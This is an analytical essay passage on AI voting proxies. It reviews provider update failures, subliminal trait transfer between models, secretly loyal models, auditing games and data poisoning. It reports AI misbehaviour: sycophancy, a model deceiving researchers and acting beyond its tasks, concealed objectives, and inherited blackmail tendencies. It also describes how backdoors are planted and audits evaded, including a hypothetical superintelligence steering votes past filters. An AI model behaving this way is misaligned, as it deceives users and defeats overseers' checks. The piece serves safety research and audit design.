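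Persuasiveness also varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Claude had also come first in Google DeepMind's discussions, where the audience was another AI. The two results may reflect the same skill. If so, a citizen who picks the strongest advocate also gets the adviser most able to change her mind.

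A pooled audit would miss this kind of influence, just as it would miss a ballot phrase that swayed citizens and proxies alike. Election authorities could look for it by randomly assigning volunteers to providers and comparing the groups' opinions a year later. They would need about 39,000 people with each provider to have a four in five chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two providers. Detecting influence that both providers' proxies had in common would also require a group without a proxy.

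## Provider updates that changed every user's assistant at once: GPT-4o and Grok

AI companies can change every user's assistant with one update, and a provider of voting proxies could do the same. Some updates have had effects the companies neither wanted nor foresaw. The companies have published accounts of how these changes got past testing and how long they lasted.

### GPT-4o learns to flatter

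On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The sycophantic new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the cause to training. The model writes answers, and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

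An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

0.6 + 0.3*w* > 0.8 − 0.4*w*,

which happens once *w* passes about 0.29. A provider that trained proxies on citizens' ratings would run the same risk, because a citizen may reward a pleasant explanation without checking the vote.

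OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction, although measuring whether people like a model is a poor safeguard against flattery.

OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the fault reached everyone, but OpenAI could also fix it quickly. If users had run their own copies, many might have kept the faulty version for months.

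OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for staying within its authority and one for reporting what it had done. Testing can therefore stop a bad update if the company has a test for that fault, but a provider might have no test for bias in how its assistant votes on matters concerning the provider.

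### Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 in the morning on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions for the version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the normal review, but did not name the person who made it or explain how it got through.

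The May edit was at least the second such case that year. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused xAI founder Elon Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit. The February edit is closer to capture than the May one because it shielded the provider's head from criticism, whether or not Musk knew about it.

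After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions so that anyone could review them. It also promised extra checks on employees' edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally restored some old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. When a thread contained extremist posts, Grok echoed them. xAI staff noticed the next morning and found the cause by experimenting with the instructions. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then deleted the old code, rebuilt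 the surrounding system and published the new instructions.

According to Jewish Insider, xAI told members of Congress in a letter that the language model itself was not to blame. That is plausible, but users got the same posts either way. The remedies from May were poorly suited to the July fault because they mainly guarded against employees editing the instructions directly. Publishing instructions helps only if the published text includes everything the model receives.

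Other lawmakers (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked whether xAI had seen any sign of antisemitism in testing before it released updates on May 14 and July 4, and if so, why it released them anyway.

### A slower discovery at Anthropic

These faults were easy to see because Grok's replies were public and many users recognized GPT-4o's flattery. A bias that changed a few votes in a hundred would be far less visible, so neither incident is much help in estimating how soon anyone would notice it. A case from 2026 is somewhat closer to that situation and better documented.

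In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The model continued to work but increasingly lost track of why it was doing things.
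- On April 16, it told the models to keep their messages short, which made their code worse.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied widely because the changes affected different users at different times. At first, Anthropic could hardly distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to find. Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

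The instruction to write shorter messages had passed several weeks of testing. Only after the complaints did Anthropic run a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance. That is close to the 3.5-point tilt that would reverse the power grid vote, though the two measures are different. A tilt in votes would probably be harder to notice, because programmers can run their code to see whether it works, while citizens have no equally quick way to check a vote.

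Even a brief fault could affect many votes if proxies answered ten thousand ballot questions a year.

| Change | Time in effect | Ballot questions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | about 5 days | about 140 |
| Grok's old instructions, July | 16 hours | about 18 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 34 days | about 930 |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 15 days | about 410 |
| Claude Code, shorter messages | 4 days | about 110 |

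xAI's statement does not include how long the May change lasted. Restoring the old software would not undo votes already cast, so somebody would have to decide which votes to hold again.

### What a certificate would have to cover

Even after an election authority tests a proxy and certifies it as faithful, the provider that hosts it can change it the next day. Of the changes in the table, only the GPT-4o update altered the model itself. The others altered instructions, settings or the code around the model, and programmers who used the same Claude models without Anthropic's tools had no trouble. A certificate covering only the model would have stayed valid throughout the Grok and Claude Code episodes.

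The American government faced this problem with "Grok for Government". According to Capitol Releases, ten members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether changes to it needed formal review or approval, and warned of the risk if Musk could still alter its outputs.

Personal agents already give a few companies this kind of power over millions of people. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in its first month and a half. Around the start of October, about 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years. Meta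 also plans a version in which even it could not view users' content. That would keep a citizen's record private, but Meta could still change the model that reads it.

OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. On December 2, 2026, the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. They had previously been limited to more expensive plans. They are on by default for OpenAI's large business customers, according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

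Neither agent votes for anyone, but both show how a provider's own interests could affect a proxy. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, which gives Meta a reason to prefer an agent that buys more. To reduce costs, OpenAI began sending some of the Dots' tasks in November to models that need less computing power, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). One of its newer models costs about a seventh as much as the earlier flagship on harder everyday tasks. A voting provider could likewise pass the authority's tests with its best model, then give dull ballot questions to a cheaper one. A certificate would therefore have to specify which model handles which questions, as well as the instructions, settings and code.

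### Four controls on updates

The strictest control is for the authority to certify the complete system and forbid the provider to change any part of it until the authority has tested the replacement. This would keep the test results relevant. But whoever edited Grok's instructions in May ignored a rule, so the authority would still need proof of which version was running.

Keeping versions fixed delays security patches. If attackers found a way to hijack proxies by planting text in a briefing, the provider might write a defence in a day and then wait weeks for approval while every proxy remained exposed. People who draft ballot questions could also test their wording on a version that never changed. The approved version might also be faulty, so the provider should be free to return to an earlier certified version at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, unless that would reopen a known security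 hole.

Notice before updates is cheaper. With two weeks' warning, auditors could run the old and new versions on the same citizens' records and past ballots, then count the votes that changed in each direction. They could do this without interviewing anyone, and a shift towards one side would be fairly easy to see. (They could still miss a backdoor that none of the past ballots triggered.)

A written notice alone would achieve less, because a provider can only describe the effects it knows about. OpenAI could have accurately announced that GPT-4o would make better use of feedback, and nobody would have learned that it would start flattering users. xAI could not have given notice of its accident in July. Attackers can also use notice of a security fix to find the hole before the provider has closed it. The provider could inform only the auditors at first, but citizens would then have to rely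 on them.

Asking each citizen for consent may be less democratic than it sounds, because citizens asked to approve a technical update to a proxy would probably accept it unread or ignore the request. After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, it added notices and an easy way to change the setting. Most users still kept the new default, even though they were mostly people who used the tool for their work.

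If silence counted as refusal, inattentive citizens would keep old proxies with known security holes. Updates would also reach people unevenly. If older people updated later and the new version was more accurate, their votes would be less accurate for months, which could tilt a result. Consent makes more sense for changes that people can judge, such as whether the proxy should follow their wishes or its idea of their interests.

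A delay before important votes would give people time to find faults. A new version might have to run for 35 days, longer than any fault in the table lasted, before it could vote on the superintelligence or its provider. But people found those faults by using the new versions, so leaving a version unused during the delay would reveal very little. It should instead cast practice votes that auditors and willing citizens could check, or handle minor questions for a few percent of citizens, chosen at random. Anthropic now plans trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make its models less capable.

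Delaying updates before important votes is workable only if it happens rarely. With thousands of questions a year, an important vote would nearly always be coming up soon, and a freeze before each one would stop updates altogether. Holding the important votes on four fixed dates a year would reduce the frozen time to 140 days. Even then, a security hole discovered on the first day of a freeze could stay open for the five weeks before the votes that attackers would most like to influence.

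An exception for emergencies would solve that problem but make capture easier, because a provider could put an unwanted change into an urgent fix. A superintelligence skilled at finding security holes could create a real emergency whenever one was useful. It would be safer to allow the fix but bar the repaired proxies from the important vote until auditors had tested them. Citizens could vote by hand instead, though turnout would probably be low, or the authority could postpone the vote. A few weeks' delay would usually do little harm, unless the motion was to stop something the superintelligence was already doing.

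## When one model trains another: subliminal learning

A superintelligence that did the provider's work would train the proxies as well as update them, and the circularity argument starts from this point. Experiments since 2025 have shown that one AI model can pass a preference to another through training data, even when no one reading the data would find that preference in it.

Developers already use models to train other models. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. The teacher may write synthetic training data, which are examples for the student to copy. It may also supply its probabilities for each possible next word, which carry more information than the text alone. Models also filter training texts and grade other models' answers. A provider that needed millions of cheap proxies would have good reasons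 to do all of this. The superintelligence could write practice ballots with sample votes and explanations, then grade the proxies' attempts.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. Their best-known experiment has four steps.

1. Researchers instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
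2. They ask it to continue short lists of random numbers, and throw away any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the original model and never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings.

A control student learned from lists that the same model wrote without the instruction. According to a press notice from Nature Asia, students named the teacher's favourite more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and students picked up malicious tendencies as well as favourite animals.

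*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, University of Zurich, 2026) repeated the animal experiment on smaller models that anyone can download. It confirmed the effect and then tested preferences for politicians. A control student based on Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher instructed to love Trump, a Qwen student named Trump in about 78 percent. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals.

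Reading the lists would not have helped anyone tell which teacher was biased. Given one list from a biased teacher and one from a neutral teacher, a simple classifier would pick the biased teacher's list about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

The Zurich experiments also showed limits to the effect. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers instructed to love those animals. A model from the French company Mistral was almost unaffected, and nobody has explained why.

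### Why the starting point matters

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

A hypothetical model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for owls equals *b*, and the number it writes equals *a* + 0.5*b*. Researchers make a teacher by raising *b* to 1, so the teacher writes 0.5. They then train a student, whose weights also start at 0, to write 0.5. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the number, so the student ends up with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. Training on a single number has given the student a fifth of the teacher's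 preference for owls.

Now suppose the student comes from a different model, in which the number equals *a* − 0.5*b*. Learning to write 0.5 takes *b* to −0.2, and the student likes owls less than before.

The general argument is much the same. Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be a table of how much each output on the training questions changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by *d* shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

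*d*ᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or sideways if the outputs contain no trace of the trait. The calculation uses the same *J* for both models, which is correct when they share their starting weights, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains. The calculation does not depend on the subject of the training questions, so removing every mention of owls makes no difference.

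*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as a local statement, valid near the shared starting point, but real training takes thousands of steps, and a real teacher may have moved far from that point. The proof also gives no minimum size for the effect.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines subliminal learning over many training steps, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student recognised 55 percent of digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. About 78 percent of its training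 steps moved it very slightly towards reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that moved it in that direction, accuracy fell to about 10 percent.

In language models, much of the effect seems to come from a shift along one direction in the model's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats consistently shifts the teacher's activity, and that training on the teacher's number lists gives the student a similar shift. Cancelling the shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. Different models represent the same idea differently, so the traces a shift leaves in one model's number lists have little effect on another model.

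### Backdoors, cheating and skills

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that a favourite animal is a very simple trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits because they worried that a model's secret loyalty to a person or government might spread in the same way.

| What the teacher did | Training data | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
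| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | Number lists | 23.5% | 0% with male names or no name |
| Cheated at chess against a computer | Number lists | 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the untrained model |
| Counted letters accurately | Answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% for the untrained model |

The French rule is a backdoor, and the student learned part of it without seeing any names or French words. The same process could in principle give a proxy a rule about ballots that concern its provider, though such a rule is more complicated than spotting a name.

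The students fell well short of their teachers, which answered in French 95.5 percent of the time. The chess students and the main French ones also learned from the teacher's probabilities. With the text alone, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French at most 17 percent of the time. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) likewise found that backdoors passed poorly through text and better through probabilities. These results are somewhat reassuring if the proxies come from an outside company that sees only the superintelligence's text, but a provider that ran both systems would also have the probabilities.

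*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued in June that the whole effect was a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) responded in November. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87 percent of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so only 3 percent of the time. But with 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect.

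Both conditions would suit a proxy provider. Small add-ons are an obvious way to personalise one base model for millions of citizens, and a superintelligence could write as much training data as anyone wanted.

### Grading without writing

A cautious society might let people write all the training examples and have the superintelligence only grade the proxies' work. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. A neutral student model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge, a copy of the same model instructed to love a particular animal, picked the best and worst lists. Training on these choices increased the student's preference for the judge's animal, and training on the reversed choices decreased it.

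The effect was clear for cats and lions and weaker for pandas. The researchers computed the choices from the judge's internal probabilities instead of asking it for a verdict, which gave a cleaner signal than ordinary grading would. Still, the only information the student got from each choice was which list was better, and this was enough to produce the effect.

### Transfer between different base models

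The first paper found that traits mostly failed to pass between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same when they trained a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family with a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The student got 9.5 percent of the counts right, compared with 9.3 percent for a control student.

Later work has qualified this finding but not overturned it. Feng and colleagues found some weak transfer between base models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also detected particular traits passing between model families, with more background noise.

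Ordinary text is a more serious exception. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) used a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general prompts, removed the few about sensitive Chinese topics, and trained a Llama model on the rest. The Llama model then denied about 35 percent of the documented facts, up from about 1 percent before training.

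Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar effect when Gemini 3 Flash was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started from different weights. Flash picked up Pro's habit of doubting that the year was 2026 and its tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test.

These cases may not be strictly subliminal, because ordinary text can contain faint clues to the trait. Feng and colleagues describe another team's report that traits crossed between models through carefully filtered answers, and later work that found subtle traces that people and AI judges could often spot. Conmy's result may have a similar explanation, since general political content could have survived the filter. If so, auditors could look for such clues, but the filters in all these experiments missed them.

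Selecting training data can also transfer a trait to a student model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using a small model to pick 25,000 pairs of answers from an existing collection of 740,000, without writing any new ones. Training on these pairs made several student models more sycophantic or more malicious, depending on which trait the selection favoured.

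### From favourite animals to votes

Inheriting a way of judging plans would be more dangerous than inheriting a love of owls, which would make a proxy odd but not captured. Suppose the superintelligence rates centralised projects slightly higher than most people do, and the proxies it trains pick up that habit. It will then propose such projects, and the proxies will assess them by the same standard. The votes will favour its plans, even if it wrote every training example honestly and nobody intended the result.

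The student models in these experiments did not represent citizens. A proxy would have a record of its citizen's views, which might overwrite anything it picked up from its teacher. Conmy's work gives some support for this. Adding 660 prompts about China to the training data, with honest answers from a different model, cut the student's rate of denial from more than 30 percent to about 5 percent.

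But those answers dealt with the subject on which the student had gone wrong. A citizen's record might contain nothing about auditing a superintelligence, and the underlying model would then fill the gap, as seems to happen on Habermolt. In the power grid vote, the result flips if an extra 3.5 out of every 100 opponents' proxies vote the wrong way. Suppose one opponent in five has a record that leaves the question open. The habit would then have to change 3.5 votes out of 20, or roughly one in six.

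None of these studies tested whether a hidden preference survives in a model that has a detailed personal record. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by building two sets of proxies from the same volunteers' records, one with a biased teacher and one with a neutral teacher, and counting the votes that differed.

A difference in size might also offer some protection, because a superintelligence would probably be far larger than a cheap proxy, and models of different sizes cannot share all their weights. But Kitkana and Arora point out that developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher because it then learns better. The provider would therefore have a legitimate reason to choose the riskier design.

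A trait might also outlast the teacher that introduced it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each new student learned from the one before it. A measure of the trait inside the model fell sharply at the first step, then much more slowly over the next nine generations. If the trend continued, about half of the teacher's level would remain after thirty generations. The experiment tested one harmless trait in one small model, and every student started from the same base weights. Still, a provider that trained each year's proxies on the previous year's could not assume that an old bias would fade.

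All of this can happen by accident, and a superintelligence that wanted to influence its voters could do it better. It could try thousands of datasets on copies of the proxies, keep those that moved votes in the direction it wanted, and drop any that the auditors' filters flagged. The experiments give no upper limit on how well that would work, since they used simple tools and much weaker models.

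### What an unrelated base model would prevent

The obvious precaution is to build the proxies on a base model that shares no weights with the superintelligence. This should block most of what passes through number lists and other meaningless data, probably including backdoors of the French kind. It seems worth requiring because the burden would be small compared with the risk.

Switching the proxies to a different base model would not stop biases passed on through ordinary explanations or the choice of training examples. The new base model would also have its own biases, and it may have been trained on text that the superintelligence had already spread online. The superintelligence could also still write the briefings that the proxies read before voting.

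Some defences act during training instead. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, reduced the transfer of malicious answers from 29.55 percent to 6.45 percent with little loss of skill. Another method, liminal training, penalises the student early in training for moving away from the base model's usual outputs. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it worked better than paraphrasing the data. But in the digit experiment, it only lowered the student's accuracy from 55 percent to 49. Feng and colleagues found that several other ways of holding a student close to its starting point strengthened the transfer. An election authority could not yet require any of these methods with much confidence.

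Traits that nobody has thought of are harder to defend against. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that needs no description of the trait in advance. The paper tests the method on a single model and assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which a backdoor would not do.

Changing the teacher has worked better than deleting suspicious examples. When the Google DeepMind team dropped the prompts that mentioned dates, Gemini's responses still expressed doubt about the year almost as often. The doubts largely disappeared when the team kept those prompts but used answers from other companies' models. For voting proxies, this suggests that people or unrelated models should write and grade all the examples about the superintelligence's own powers.

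It is hard to know which examples matter. In both Conmy's and Google DeepMind's work, the tendency to blackmail depended on prompts that invited the model to play a role, which was not obvious beforehand. In Conmy's version, deleting those prompts left the blackmail rate at about 26 percent, while having a different model answer them cut it to 8.7 percent. The examples that tilt votes on a superintelligence's powers might likewise be about an unrelated subject, and an authority that replaced only the examples about those powers would miss them.

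## Hidden loyalties: can auditors find a proxy's concealed objective?

A proxy with a hidden loyalty votes as its citizen would until it gets a chance to serve someone else. Researchers usually call this a secret loyalty, and they call the person or organisation it serves the "principal". Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Subliminal learning, by contrast, can bias a proxy without anyone intending it.

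Loyalties differ in how many situations activate them and in how freely the model chooses what to do. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects. It might make a proxy vote no whenever a ballot question contains a certain phrase. A proxy with a broad loyalty would work out for itself which questions matter to its provider and how to help. It might change a vote, or ask its citizen a leading question the week before. An auditor searching for a trigger phrase would miss this loyalty because it doesn't depend on one.

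In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned about AI systems that are secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions. Someone seizing power normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but loyal machines would obey. With voting proxies, whoever they secretly served might not need a coup, because it could win the votes that extended its powers. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* also warns that loyal systems could take over AI research and tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty. Replacing the proxies every year would then not remove the loyalty.

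*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues) reports that people have already found a publicly available model checking one individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI automates AI research. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses attackers who plant a loyalty through the training data. The attacker might be a foreign power, an employee or an AI with its own aims. For voting proxies, that AI could be the superintelligence they direct.

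### Anthropic's auditing game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers hides something in a model and other groups try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that companies use in training. It had learned about these flaws from invented documents, which described flaws such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective.

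Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams searched the training data, where the invented documents were a strong clue. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret, and tried unusual prompts that got around the model's training not to reveal the objective. Some of these prompts made the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it was more likely to reveal it.

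*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly had a 0 percent success rate in that game under realistic conditions.

An election authority should therefore insist on seeing the weights and training data of any proxy it certifies. A provider may prefer to offer only a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. In a later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. But Marks and colleagues' game is limited evidence, because it involved only one model and four teams, and the teams knew there was something to find.

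### An AI investigator and 56 models

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism about laws to regulate AI. They trained each behaviour in two ways and then used two methods to teach the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in all.

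The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus reports from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
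| Conversation, plus many varied openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools made the investigator perform worse. The honesty adjustment led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating these false reports. In another case, the automated auditor's reports accurately described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

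How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the auditing tools. Success averaged 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points, and tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse on average than conversation. Access to the weights is therefore a less reliable way to find a concealed objective than the 2025 game suggests.

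Two of the behaviours resemble what a captured proxy might do. The first is a bias against AI regulation. In one group of models, the investigator noticed it in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, but in 15 of 16 with the best tools. The second is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while behaving normally with everyone else. A proxy could likewise behave differently with auditors. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this behaviour in the models, but the investigator could detect it by having them write the user's messages, because they invented users who worked at Anthropic.

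Repeating an audit helps, but less than the averages suggest. Ten independent attempts would find the behaviour about 92 percent of the time if each had a 22 percent chance of success, but less than half the time if each had a 1 in 16 chance. Ten attempts also produce a hundred guesses to check. Because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

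A stronger investigator would probably do better today. But the hidden behaviours came from short, separate training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that developed throughout a model's training.

Sheshadri and colleagues also accidentally trained many of their models to write the user's next message after finishing their own, because of a mistake in the training data. They found this only when they scanned 11,060 transcripts for unexpected behaviour, and they had to correct the data and retrain the models.

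### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger gave models a loyalty to a particular politician. The models behaved like normal assistants unless a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, in which case they encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70 percent of conversations designed to activate the loyalty, at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

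Auditors tried five fixed black-box techniques on seven versions of the model. When they did not know the politician's name, they found nothing in 3,150 answers, even in the one-third of tests where they knew what activated the loyalty. When they knew the name but not the activating condition, their best result was 5 successes in 30, from direct questions. The best result was 1 in 30 for versions trained on a smaller share of loyal examples.

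The auditor of a voting proxy has an advantage because the list of suspects is short and would include the provider, its owners, the government and the superintelligence. Kwon and colleagues also think that having a specific principal to look for gives defenders a place to start. An auditor could write pairs of ballot questions that differ only in which company benefits, then compare the votes. Lamerton and Roger did something similar by substituting other politicians' names. When the auditor had full knowledge of the loyalty, the five techniques drew loyal behaviour 18 percent of the time for the real principal and 4 to 8 percent for the others. An auditor would need about 110 trials with each name to tell 18 percent from 6 percent reliably.

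Such comparisons are necessary because a model with no hidden loyalty can appear to have one. In one automated audit, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations before any loyalty training and in 40 percent after it.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Some of the training conversations were poisoned, meaning that someone had added them to plant the loyalty. An AI monitor read random samples of 100 conversations and rated how worrying each one was. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about a thirty-second was poisoned, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating was. The samples were small. The monitor gave a lower rating to roughly half or more of the poisoned conversations, but an auditor needs only one good clue to start an investigation.

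The poisoned conversations were fairly easy for the monitor to spot because they encouraged political violence. A conversation that made centralised power grids sound slightly more attractive would be much harder to spot, and lists of numbers that carry a preference would show no visible sign of it.

### How little poisoned data can be enough

In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a model during its initial training. About the same number worked for every model size they tested, up to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models were trained on far more text. A superintelligence that published millions of documents could easily include a few hundred of this kind, even if it had no part in building the proxies.

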